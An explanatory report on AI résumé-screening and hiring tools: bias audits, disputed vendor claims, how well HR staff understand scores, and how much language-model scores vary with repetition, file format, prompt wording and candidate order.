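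The auditors, from Northeastern University, inspected the source code, internal documents and records of seven models built for clients. They also had the full data for one of these models. They confirmed that the code applied the 80% rule correctly and that models didn't use race or sex as inputs. They then tried, unsuccessfully, to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the employee data a client would supply.

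The auditors did find one gap, which was that the software let data scientists upload a model without running the bias test. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the right to publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson makes public the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the audit team says they didn't materially write or change the methods or results.

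These safeguards make the result credible, but it covers only part of what an employer would want to know. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the 80% rule or examine combined groups such as Black women, and the company's test didn't cover age or disability. The auditors also didn't investigate whether the games predict job performance. Pymetrics showed them its own validation results in confidence, and they urged the company to publish those results.

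The audit also did not cover pymetrics' checks on models already in use. The people in the test group had played the games in the past and might differ from applicants for a particular job, so a model could pass the test and still have an adverse impact on real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues later examined this possibility using pymetrics' records.

Other vendors use the word "audit" for different kinds of checks. According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), HireVue hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, while Humanly had an outside company check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language. In a press release, HireVue quotes one audit's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined only one assessment, for early-career candidates, which HireVue calls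 representative.

### Claims that were challenged

HireVue once used algorithms to analyze applicants' facial expressions in video interviews. According to the privacy group EPIC (2021), the company claimed that its tools could measure traits such as "emotional intelligence". EPIC argued that the tools were unproven and prone to bias, and it complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

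HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its screening. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company had stopped using it in March 2020, after internal research showed that it no longer added much to the analysis of applicants' words. Employers learned this about ten months later. EPIC presents the change as a response to its complaint, and HireVue acknowledged the public outcry, so the research may not have been the main reason.

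In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FTC to investigate the consulting firm Aon for advertising its online tests as "bias-free" and having "no adverse impact". The ACLU alleges that a personality test disadvantages autistic people and that a game-like reasoning test, gridChallenge, produces racial disparities. Some of the evidence comes from Aon. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), a study by the company found that non-white test-takers scored lower on average than white ones, with the largest gap for Black test-takers.

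A lower average score for one group doesn't always lead to adverse impact, because the cut-off also matters. Suppose two groups' scores follow a bell curve, and one group's average is half a standard deviation lower (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). If the cut-off is the higher group's average, 50% of that group and 31% of the other pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.62. If the employer lowers the cut-off by one standard deviation, 84% and 69% pass, and the ratio rises to 0.82. The same test would fail the 80% rule at one employer and pass it at another, so a vendor can't promise "no adverse impact" without knowing the cut-off.

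### Do tracking systems reject 75 percent of résumés?

This claim usually comes from people advising job seekers. For example, the University of Ottawa's business school repeats it in *Beating the Bots*, on its Telfer Knowledge Hub. Cangrade calls it a "commonly held belief" while arguing that AI works better than keyword matching.

The claim does not seem to come from a study. Assaf (2020), in *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, traced it through articles that cited one another to Preptel, a company that sold résumé help and closed in 2013, but found no data. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) had also named Preptel as the probable source, and passed on the company's résumé tips.

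Assaf goes too far in the other direction when she concludes that tracking systems don't reject applicants. Knockout rules can reject them, and some products can automatically reject anyone below a cut-off. A newer rebuttal is also weak. *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026), from the career tools company Enhancv, reports that 23 of 25 recruiters interviewed (92%) said their system doesn't automatically reject résumés. Even if the recruiters had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. The 92% is also a share of recruiters, not of résumés, and one large employer with automatic rejection could turn away more applicants than many small ones receive. There seems to be no reliable figure for the overall share of résumés that are rejected automatically.

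### When the vendor doesn't know

A vendor may not be able to answer an employer's question because no single company knows how the whole system works. Suppose a tool that uses a language model gives the analyst applicant a low score. The model's maker knows how it trained the model but not how the vendor uses it. The vendor knows the instructions it gave the model but may not know who applies to this employer. The integrator, which connects the tool to the tracking system, knows which parts of the application the tool receives. The employer knows the cut-off and whom it hired, but may see only a label.

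Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors often bought facial analysis from specialist companies and so couldn't audit it thoroughly.

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that testing each part separately can miss discrimination that appears only when the parts work together. Suppose a parser reads every résumé from one group but only 90% of those from another. The ranking software then advances 50% of the first group's readable résumés and 42.5% of the second's, an impact ratio of 0.85. Each part is above the 0.8 threshold, but together they advance 50% of the first group and about 38% of the second, a ratio of 0.77. The parser's maker and the ranking vendor could each report a passing result even though the employer's combined process falls below the threshold.

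Missing records make it harder to find the cause. Vendors may lack reliable data on applicants' race or sex, or may not be legally allowed to use it to build their models. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and employers may not record their settings. Nobody could then work out why an applicant got a low score six months earlier.

### Why vendors keep secrets

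Vendors also have reasons to withhold what they do know. Wilson and colleagues, writing with pymetrics staff, explain that a company wants to be transparent with customers without letting a competitor copy its product, and that it has to protect the personal data of the people whose results it used. Cangrade warns that applicants already cheat by adding keywords in white text, which the software can read but a recruiter can't see, and publishing detailed scoring rules would make such tricks easier.

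These are good reasons to protect source code, exact weights and personal data, but weaker reasons to withhold selection rates or validation results, which show how well a tool works without revealing how to build it. Pymetrics kept its model-building code private but published the code for its bias test. It also gave prospective clients a technical overview and its fairness-testing procedure if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Employers may therefore be able to get more information from a vendor than its website offers.

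## What do HR staff understand about the scores?

Recruiters can usually say what they asked a screening tool to look for, but many can't explain how it produced a score or ranking. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which record what people say they know. In two recent experiments, HR staff instead answered questions with right and wrong answers, and they typically got about half of them right or fewer.

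### What recruiters can and can't explain

For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021), Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and other HR professionals, most of them in North America, between June and September 2020. Eight mainly discussed sourcing software, which finds people who haven't applied for the job. The other seven discussed assessments such as games, written tests and video interviews. Four of the sourcing users had taught themselves to use the software from webinars and whatever they could find online.

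Some participants explained the software by comparing it with consumer products, such as the dating site eHarmony and the music service Pandora. One recruiter "liked" candidates' profiles to teach the tool what to look for, as a Pandora listener might with songs. After the recruiter liked several people who worked at Google, the tool suggested only Google employees, and the recruiter had no precise way to correct it. Another recruiter avoided voting on suggestions because the votes might change what colleagues saw on the employer's account. Both recruiters knew that votes affected the results, but not how much or for which users.

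Recruiters could sometimes work out what had gone wrong by reading the résumé. The recruiter who avoided voting had searched for people with experience in Python, a programming language, and found that the top match had used it only occasionally. She could see that the tool had matched the word without accounting for its context. This check works only for candidates whose résumés the recruiter opens.

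Fernandez Cruz (2024), in *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, interviewed 42 US recruiters in 2020 and 2021 who filled jobs that attract many applicants. They used software to find candidates, and 36 of them used LinkedIn Recruiter. They knew the search filters well and could describe how they used job titles, skills and locations. They also used graduation years to estimate candidates' ages. But they could not see how the software ranked the results. One technical recruiter wondered why it had proposed someone who lacked what she needed. In such cases, recruiters relied on their own judgment.

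Some scores in a candidate's file come from recruiters rather than software. A recruiter at an education nonprofit told Fernandez Cruz that his team rated candidates' leadership from 1 to 5 by reading their LinkedIn profiles and making a "best guess". They then uploaded each rating to the candidate's file, where a colleague could easily mistake it for a calculated score.

*Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) studied screening more directly. Sheard interviewed 23 people in Australia between March 2022 and March 2023, including 18 recruiters and other HR staff. Thirteen of the 18 had used tools that parse résumés, score assessments or analyze video interviews. She asked participants to describe in as much detail as they could how these tools worked, including what they measured, what they predicted and what data they were trained on.

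Recruiters could describe the parts they had set up themselves. One had chosen the time limits for answers in video interviews. Another had given the vendor assessment results from 50 top-performing graduates, so that the model could look for similar people. Participants also understood some of the risks, such as that a gap in someone's work history can be a clue to their sex or a disability.

Some recruiters had helped vendors build a custom model, and they described what it was meant to predict with phrases such as "a good fit", "ideal person" and "success in the role". These phrases don't specify which data represented "success", which could be a manager's rating after a year or simply inclusion on a list of strong employees.

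Recruiters knew least about the vendor's own training data. Vendors usually didn't disclose where it came from, and only one participant raised the risks, asking, "Who are you really comparing [a candidate] against?" Two participants asked their vendors whether the software put people with accents at a disadvantage. The vendors assured them it didn't, but provided no evidence.

More specific information was available from at least one vendor. Sheard cites a 2022 document in which HireVue says its speech-to-text software gets fewer than 10% of words wrong on average for English speakers in the US, but 22% for non-native speakers from China. Only 6% of the job applicants in one of HireVue's training datasets were from Australia and New Zealand. Sheard doesn't name the vendors that gave the assurances about accents, so HireVue may not have been one of them, but the two recruiters could have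 requested error rates by accent.

These three studies are several years old, and nearly all the interviews took place before language models became common in hiring. Sheard thinks recruiters' knowledge has probably improved since her study.

### When recruiters misunderstand a tool

*Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025), a more recent but much smaller study, examines a recruitment firm whose software ranks the people in the firm's candidate database for each job. Recruiters write a job description and enter it into the software. The two recruiters interviewed didn't know that the software discards their description if the client has supplied its own.

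In the earlier example, adding "forecasting" to the job advertisement raised the analyst applicant's similarity score from 0.67 to 0.87. At this firm, a recruiter might learn by phone that the client needs forecasting and add it to the description, but the ranking wouldn't change. The recruiter would probably think the top-ranked candidates were good at forecasting.

The recruiters also lacked access to the criteria and weights. One rule strongly favors candidates who live near the employer. The software showed an ordered list without scores, so recruiters couldn't tell how much the first and tenth candidates' scores differed. They saw the software mainly as a search tool, while the firm's developers saw it mainly as a ranking tool. Someone who thinks they are searching may not ask why one result comes before another.

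Three interviews at one firm can't show how common these misunderstandings are. But because the researchers also interviewed a developer, they could compare the recruiters' beliefs with what the software did. Most interview studies can't do this, so they may miss mistakes participants don't know they are making.

Recruiters may not know that a filter exists. Sheard cites a 2021 report that LinkedIn, without recruiters' knowledge, automatically filtered out candidates whose profiles listed a country other than the job's.

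### Who knows how the cut-off works

An employer that sets its own cut-off score should be able to explain it, but the explanation may have little to do with the job. One talent acquisition manager in the study by Li and colleagues chose a cut-off by looking at how many people had completed the assessment and how their scores were distributed. The manager wanted to keep the time saved by the software's ranking while still applying some human judgment. The manager also marked answers by hand and treated a large difference between the two scores as a problem.

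An HR consultant in the same study, who had a background in workplace psychology, said that employers should never use game-based assessment scores as a hard cut-off, only as a supplement to other information about a candidate. People with access to similar scores can therefore have quite different ideas of what the scores are for.

What buyers know about a tool may also not reach the recruiters who use it. A vice president of HR told Li and colleagues that the company paid for an assessment only after workplace psychologists and lawyers had checked it for validity and adverse impact and approved it. The vice president also said that the company's recruiters didn't understand how a new screening chatbot worked and resisted using it. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that such gaps in knowledge get worse when several companies each develop part of a tool.

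Recruiters may not look at the information behind a score even when it is available. *Better Together* (2025) describes micro1's AI interviewer, which scores each candidate from 0 to 100 and rates individual skills on a four-level scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Recruiters also get a link to the video and full transcript, but they typically don't use it. A recruiter who sees only that a candidate scored 74 can't tell which answers lowered the score.

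### An experiment with 410 HR managers

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) used an online experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany to test whether explaining a score helps recruiters understand it. They also examined whether the effect depends on AI literacy, the knowledge a person needs to understand, question and use an AI system's output.

Kalff and Simbeck copied part of a dashboard that the vendor CVViZ uses to advertise its résumé-screening software. It shows a ranked list of applicants with a grade and a "skill match" for each. The candidate in first place has an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below. The dashboard shows no reason for this, so a recruiter can't tell whether other criteria outweighed skills or the software made a mistake. Kalff and Simbeck worked from promotional material, and paying customers may see more information.

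All participants first assessed the dashboard without any explanations. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to a second version, which added one of three kinds of explanation. For the analyst applicant, they might look like this:

- **Important features** list what influenced her result, such as her SQL skills, her experience and the lack of Tableau. The version in the experiment didn't show how much each feature counted.
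- **What-if statements** describe a change that would lead to a different result, such as "With Tableau, this applicant would have an A." Researchers call these counterfactuals.
- **Ranking criteria** describe what the software looks for in general, such as "Skills count most, followed by experience."

For each version, participants assessed five factual statements, including "The person in second place has more suitable skills" and "The data foundation is known." They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The last answer was correct when the dashboard didn't contain enough information. Someone guessing at random would get about 1.67 of the five right on average.

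Kalff and Simbeck measured AI literacy by asking participants to rate themselves on 15 statements, such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions." They classed 91 managers as having low AI literacy, 185 as medium and 134 as high. These groups therefore reflect how much managers thought they knew about AI, while the five statements tested whether they could read this dashboard.

The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

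| Explanation | Self-rated AI literacy | Without explanation | With explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | Low | 2.70 | 2.48 | 0.41 |
| Important features | Medium | 2.75 | 2.95 | 0.33 |
| Important features | High | 1.98 | 3.35 | Below 0.001 |
| What-if statements | Low | 2.93 | 2.36 | 0.031 |
| What-if statements | Medium | 2.59 | 2.32 | 0.11 |
| What-if statements | High | 2.29 | 2.55 | 0.18 |
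| Ranking criteria | Low | 2.73 | 2.17 | 0.03 |
| Ranking criteria | Medium | 2.68 | 2.20 | 0.004 |
| Ranking criteria | High | 2.48 | 2.04 | 0.007 |

Without explanations, every group did slightly better than guessing. A manager who knew the answer to one statement and guessed the other four would average 2.33, and one who knew two and guessed three would average 3. Seven of the nine groups had averages between those figures.

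Explanations mostly didn't help. Showing ranking criteria lowered the scores of all three groups, and showing what-if statements lowered the scores of managers with low self-rated literacy. Showing important features made a clear difference only to managers with high self-rated literacy.

Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. Kalff and Simbeck asked them to rate how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible, useful and actionable each dashboard was. Average ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each kind of explanation, although the increases weren't statistically significant for managers with low self-rated literacy. Among those in the medium-literacy group who saw ranking criteria, ratings rose by about half a point while correct answers fell from 2.68 to 2.20. A vendor that relied only on customer feedback would have missed that decline.

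### How much weight the results can bear

The one large gain, from 1.98 to 3.35, started from an unusually low score. Kalff and Simbeck call the result "astonishing" and suggest that the low starting point may be due to chance. The other two groups with high self-rated literacy scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same dashboard. Measured from the average of those two scores, the gain would be about 1.0 instead of 1.4. That is still the largest change in the experiment, and no other group reached 3.35. Important features therefore probably helped these managers, though less than the table suggests.

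The declines are less certain. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, and no group saw it twice, so some participants may have done worse the second time because they were tired or bored. Tiredness or boredom wouldn't explain why important features led to better results than ranking criteria, since participants saw each after the plain dashboard. The researchers also made nine comparisons, which increases the risk of a false positive. Under a common strict correction, a result would need a p-value below about 0.006 to count as significant. Only two results meet that threshold: the gain from important features and the decline among managers in the medium group who saw ranking criteria.

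The safer conclusion is therefore that explanations often fail to help, not that they usually do harm. The experiment also tested only whether managers could read the dashboard, so it doesn't show whether they would have made better or worse hiring decisions.

Managers who rated their AI literacy highly did worse on the plain dashboard than those who rated it low. The high groups averaged between 1.98 and 2.48, and the low groups between 2.70 and 2.93. Kalff and Simbeck interpret this as overconfidence. People familiar with AI may instead have relied on what such software normally does and answered "yes" or "no" when the dashboard didn't contain the information. Either way, an employer choosing someone to oversee a screening tool shouldn't simply pick the person who claims to know the most about AI.

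### Another gap between confidence and knowledge

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and knowledge in a test of 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. Participants used a dashboard that showed whether software was treating groups differently. The software suggested vacancies to job seekers rather than screening candidates, and the researchers generated the candidate data themselves. But the dashboard included the impact ratio, which HR teams also use to check screening tools.

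The test had nine questions about the dashboard and its measures, six of which required written answers. The median score was about 40% before participants used the dashboard for a set of tasks and 43% afterward. HR employees did no better than job seekers. Across both groups, how well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they said they already were with fairness measures (0.51).

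Most participants (42 of 70) could still use the dashboard for its simplest purpose, identifying the group that the software disadvantaged most on a characteristic of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming a characteristic such as gender instead of a group such as women. Participants who spent more time on the task did better, but neither test scores nor, among HR employees, years of HR experience predicted success. An HR manager may therefore be able to identify the group with the worst figures without knowing what those figures mean.

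Even specialists can get these measures backwards. An impact ratio close to 1 means that the groups have similar selection rates, so a higher ratio is better. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues write that a high ratio indicates unfairness. This is presumably a slip, because they explain elsewhere that people usually flag values below 0.8.

### Do a language model's reasons explain its score?

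Neither experiment tested the written reasons that some newer screening tools provide, such as the note about Tableau that came with the analyst applicant's 7 out of 10. A recruiter can check such a note against the résumé, but the note may not describe how the model reached the score.

The order in which the model writes can be a problem, because each piece of its text can depend only on the input and what it has already written. If the tool has the model write the score first, the reason it writes next is a justification that can't have influenced the score.

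If the model writes the reason before the score, the reason can influence the score. The model can still use the rest of the résumé, so the score may also depend on something the reason leaves out, such as the applicant's name or a year out of work. An employer could ask the vendor which comes first, but the answer wouldn't show whether the reason is complete.

The employer could learn more by changing the résumé and scoring it again, as in the earlier example of removing a certificate. This can also reveal something that the model's stated reason leaves out. If the applicant gets an 8 when a copy of her résumé no longer shows the year out, the gap probably affected her original score. The score might also change by chance, so the employer would need to score each version several times.

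The ranking criteria in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment were the closest thing to these reasons, since they also described in ordinary language what the software was supposed to value. Managers liked the criteria but understood the dashboard less well with them. The comparison is imperfect because the criteria described the whole ranking, while a language model usually writes about one applicant. Still, the result is a reason to test whether written reasons help recruiters understand a tool before assuming that they do.

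### Would it help to show uncertainty?

Another approach is to show recruiters how uncertain the scores are. Nair and colleagues, who found that most candidates on a hiring platform were indistinguishable, built a prototype that does this. They call the approach "humble AI", meaning that a system should make cautious predictions and disclose its uncertainty.

The prototype hides random parts of a candidate's profile, scores what remains, and repeats this many times. It uses the scores to estimate how likely the candidate is to be in each position on the list. Recruiters can switch from the usual ranking to one ordered by average position. For example, someone with an equal chance of being 4th or 60th would have an average position of 32. Recruiters also see a second list of candidates whose position is especially uncertain.

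The two rankings often produced very different shortlists. Nair and colleagues compared the top 50 candidates from each ranking for 16 job listings, and their figures imply that only about 13 people were on both shortlists for a typical listing. For a sales executive job, only one person was on both. The comparison doesn't show which shortlist was better, because nobody knew which candidates would have done the jobs well. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true order and added random errors to the scores, ranking by average position came closer to the true order.

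They then presented the prototype at a half-day workshop with 30 people, including recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers. The participants were receptive but had concerns. One pointed out that if the uncertain candidates were listed separately, recruiters might think the doubt was about the candidate rather than the software. A person with an unusual career could then look like a risky hire because the model had difficulty placing her. The researchers say a later design could combine the two lists.

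The discussion also raised the concerns that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews and that users would probably need training to understand the new display. Nair and colleagues didn't test whether participants interpreted the display correctly or would have chosen different candidates. The participants' positive reaction isn't strong evidence that it would help, because the managers in Germany also liked explanations that didn't improve their understanding.

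A simpler change would be to show recruiters the separate scores that the software already combines into a ranking. Brännström and colleagues suggest this so that recruiters can look for errors and compare the results with their own judgment. This too remains a proposal, and Kalff and Simbeck's results suggest that extra information could confuse some users.

### What training has changed

There is little evidence on whether training HR staff improves their understanding. Kalff and Simbeck recommend training on specific HR tools, but leave open which teaching methods work best. The self-taught recruiters in Li and colleagues' study may have learned a lot from webinars and daily use, but nobody tested them.

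Verheyden and colleagues came closest to measuring what HR staff understand. Their participants completed a tutorial of about nine minutes, took the test, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and then retook the test. Scores improved slightly across all 70 participants, but the improvement among the 35 HR employees wasn't statistically significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The difference between the HR employees' and job seekers' gains wasn't significant either, so the study doesn't show that HR employees learn less.

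The tutorial may have helped, but the study can't show this because participants took the first test only after completing it. A typical participant scored only about 40% on that test, just after the tutorial. The study also had no comparison group that took the test twice without using the dashboard, so some of the small improvement may have come from seeing the same questions again.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what had helped them learn. The page explaining the measures was named most often as one of the most helpful parts of the dashboard, but the 28 people who chose it averaged 45.0% on the final test, almost the same as everyone else (45.3%). The 22 who named the main results page averaged 58.1%, compared with 39.3% for the rest. People who already understood the measures may have found the results page more useful, so this difference doesn't show that the page taught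 them more.

Employers legally required to train their staff therefore can't rely on attendance records or feedback forms to show that staff understand the scores. Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short quiz questions into the software, such as one asking whether the overall fairness score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. The software could then explain whatever a user got wrong. They haven't yet tested whether this works.

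## Does the same candidate get the same score each time?

An employer can test a tool's reliability by submitting the same application more than once, without knowing who the best candidate is. Some tools return the same score every time, but tools that use a language model often don't. Even a tool that repeats its scores exactly may score a résumé differently if the applicant saves it in another file format.

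### Which methods repeat their scores

Adding up points is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Comparing the wording of two texts is also deterministic, as long as the vendor doesn't change the software. A model that predicts from past decisions is deterministic only while its weights stay fixed, so grades from Dayforce, which uses such a model, can change.

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same candidate can get different scores. A model might have a 70% chance of writing "7" as the analyst applicant's score and a 30% chance of writing "8". A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely piece of text, but scores can still vary. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the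 variation between repeated scores, depending on the model.

Randomness can also affect tools that don't ask a language model for a score. The method that Yashwant and colleagues describe compares texts deterministically, but the result could change if the language model summarizes the résumé differently.

Some models' scores vary much more between runs than others'. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine language models score each application four times on a scale of 1 to 10, using the providers' default settings. The average standard deviation between runs was 0.05 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.50 for DeepSeek V3.2, with a mean of 0.29 across the nine models. These were general-purpose models, and scores from a hiring product built on one of them could vary more or less.

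A tool can have good overall reliability and still give the same person very different scores. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, repeatedly submitted fictitious résumés to 13 versions of free chatbots and asked for scores from 1 to 100. Ten of the 13 had good or excellent reliability by a common statistical standard. The slower version of Gemini was among the three most reliable, but it had the largest variation on a single résumé, with a standard deviation equal to 29.5% of the average score. If that average were 40, the standard deviation would be about 12 points.

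Both results can be true because the reliability statistic compares the variation between runs with the differences between résumés. If a model scores strong and weak résumés very far apart, a 12-point change between runs has little effect on the statistic. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) found something similar in exam grading. One model's averaged scores had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but its repeated scores for the same answer matched exactly only 72% of the time. An employer should therefore ask a vendor for the typical change in one applicant's score as well as the overall reliability figure.

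### Model versions, file formats and wording

A vendor can change everyone's scores by switching to a new model. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave a set of résumés higher average scores than its successor, GPT-5.2. Webster found that the slower version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate nearly 30 points lower than the faster version. If a vendor switches models while a job is open, people who applied before the switch may get higher scores than equally qualified people who applied after it.

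File format can change a candidate's score even when a tool scores identical input the same way every time. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate personality traits from a résumé or online profile. Crystal gave identical results when the researchers resubmitted the same text, both immediately and a month later. But some people's "steadiness" scores roughly doubled or halved depending on whether the résumé was a PDF or plain text.

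Across all participants, the correlation between Crystal's PDF and plain-text scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the four traits. Rhea and colleagues cite a standard from psychological testing that calls for at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, when a test informs decisions about individuals. Humantic AI met this standard, with correlations of at least 0.98 between the two formats. Adding a LinkedIn address to the résumé changed its scores much more, with correlations of only 0.08 to 0.69 between the two versions, although they were scored about four months apart.

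Applicants can also describe the same experience in different words. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested six small language models and found that rewording could substantially change the scores they gave, even for models that were fairly good at identifying the stronger candidate. Two keyword-based methods were more stable, but the test favored them by keeping many of the important phrases in every version. An applicant who replaced those phrases with synonyms could still lose points with these methods.

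### How the question and the order change the result

The outcome also depends on the prompt, which is the set of instructions a vendor gives a language model. Roy, Majumdar and Deb studied this in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) by asking for the same judgment in six ways. They used GPT-5.6 to write one résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, including every required qualification. They made 14 variants of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which gave them 210 résumés in all. Fifteen experts compared some of the variants with the originals, and about 80% of their judgments matched the intended order.

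Four language models evaluated each résumé 20 times at a temperature of zero, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. The six evaluation formats were a yes-or-no decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four.

Scores from 0 to 100 reflected missing qualifications much better than yes-or-no decisions did. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, every model's average score fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the candidate less often for 12 jobs, but Nemotron-3-Ultra did so for only two. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but shortlisted both versions of the résumé every time.

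The order of candidates mattered too. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. Both of these models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

Other tests have found the opposite effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models and found an advantage for candidates listed first. They say this advantage was as large as any demographic effect they measured, but none of their planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction, so it may not have been large. An employer can't assume that a particular position helps, but it can ask whether the tool avoids the problem by scoring applicants one at a time.

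Roy and colleagues also looked for the cut-off score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120B. A candidate with a 60 would be above the cut-off for MiniMax and Nemotron but below it for the other two. If a vendor replaced MiniMax with DeepSeek and the employer kept a cut-off of 53, a candidate with a 60 would still pass, even though that score is below DeepSeek's own cut-off.

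The résumés were synthetic and no commercial product was involved, so the exact figures may not apply to tools that employers buy.

### Privacy International's trial of two products

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes the campaign group's tests, in January and February 2026, of two products that employers can buy. Manatal is an applicant tracking system, and Talenteria is a recruitment platform that uses OpenAI's models. Both score how well an applicant matches a job.

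The group created ten identical advertisements for a Legal Officer and ten for a Technologist, using descriptions of jobs it had previously advertised. It then sent one application to each advertisement, using the same CV for all ten applications to a role. It later repeated this with CVs that ChatGPT wrote from the job descriptions. The table shows some of the results.

| Product | What the group submitted repeatedly | Scores |
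|---|---|---|
| Talenteria | Legal Officer CV, written by a person | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Technologist CV, written by a person | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Technologist CV, written by ChatGPT | 4.4 to 4.57 out of 10 |
| Manatal | Technologist CV, written by a person | 28% for eight of ten, different for two |
| Manatal | Technologist CV, written by ChatGPT | 55% to 78% |
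| Talenteria | Scripted answers in the Legal Officer AI interview | 4.9 to 6.0 out of 10 |

Talenteria's scores also varied when all ten applications went to a single advertisement. During some interviews, the software repeated a question or didn't move to the next one until prompted.

The group then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Only two of the identical Legal Officer applications fell below this cut-off. The software also failed to apply the cut-off consistently. It left both of those applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7 and should have gone on to an interview. All the Technologist applications scored below 6, but it rejected only two. Both had scored 2.83, as had others that it didn't reject. An employer would therefore need to check both whether the scores are stable and whether the software follows its settings.

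The ChatGPT CVs scored higher than the human-written ones on both products, even though they were visibly unfinished. The education section of the Technologist CV still contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". On Talenteria, the lowest score for this CV was more than a point above the highest score for the human-written one. ChatGPT had reused wording from the job description, and a person who did the same might have scored just as well, so the result doesn't prove that the software favors AI writing as such.

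Small changes to the job criteria affected scores in ways that were hard to explain. When the group added proficiency in any of six languages, including English, to the Legal Officer criteria in Manatal, the candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. The software may have inferred that someone with a CV in English speaks English, but Manatal didn't explain the increase.

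The trial covered only two products, with one human-written and one ChatGPT CV for each role, so it can't show how common these problems are. The group used free trials, which may differ from what paying customers get, and Manatal described its AI features as a beta version. Still, ten identical applications are enough to show that a product can give the same application different scores.

Talenteria replied that some of the results may no longer apply because it had replaced a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation with GPT-5, changed its scoring and added a way for recruiters to override a match score. It said it releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model or scoring method. It also said employers shouldn't rely on its product alone to reject anyone. Manatal didn't reply.

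### How often chance rejects someone near the cut-off

Suppose the analyst applicant's scores average 6.2 out of 10 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the employer rejects anyone below 6. This much variation is realistic. Scores from the least consistent model that Pagan and colleagues tested varied this much, and Talenteria's ten scores for the Legal Officer CV suggest a standard deviation slightly above 0.5.

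If her scores follow a bell curve, the first step is to calculate how far the cut-off is from her average, in standard deviations:

(6 − 6.2) / 0.5 = −0.4

If a candidate's scores across repeated runs follow a bell curve, and her average is 0.4 standard deviations above the cutoff, the tool would reject her in about 34% of runs, even though she deserves to pass by its own standard.

Averaging several runs makes the score vary less. The standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for four runs it is 0.5 / √4 = 0.25. The cut-off is then 0.8 standard deviations below her average, and her chance of rejection falls to about 21%. The table gives the same calculation for other applicants.

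| Applicant's long-run average | Chance of rejection, one run | Chance of rejection, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 66% | 79% |
| 6.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6.2 | 34% | 21% |
| 6.5 | 16% | 2% |
| 7.0 | 2% | Almost 0% |

Chance is most likely to change the outcome for people close to the cut-off, so an employer could have recruiters read those applications instead of rejecting them automatically. The outcome also depends on how the tool rounds its scores. If it gave the analyst applicant only a 5, 6 or 7, with the same average and standard deviation, she would score below 6 in fewer than 5% of runs.

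Averaging a candidate's scores from several runs works only if the runs are independent. If the software stores its first answer and returns it again, four runs are no better than one. Averaging also can't correct an error that affects every run, such as a badly parsed file.

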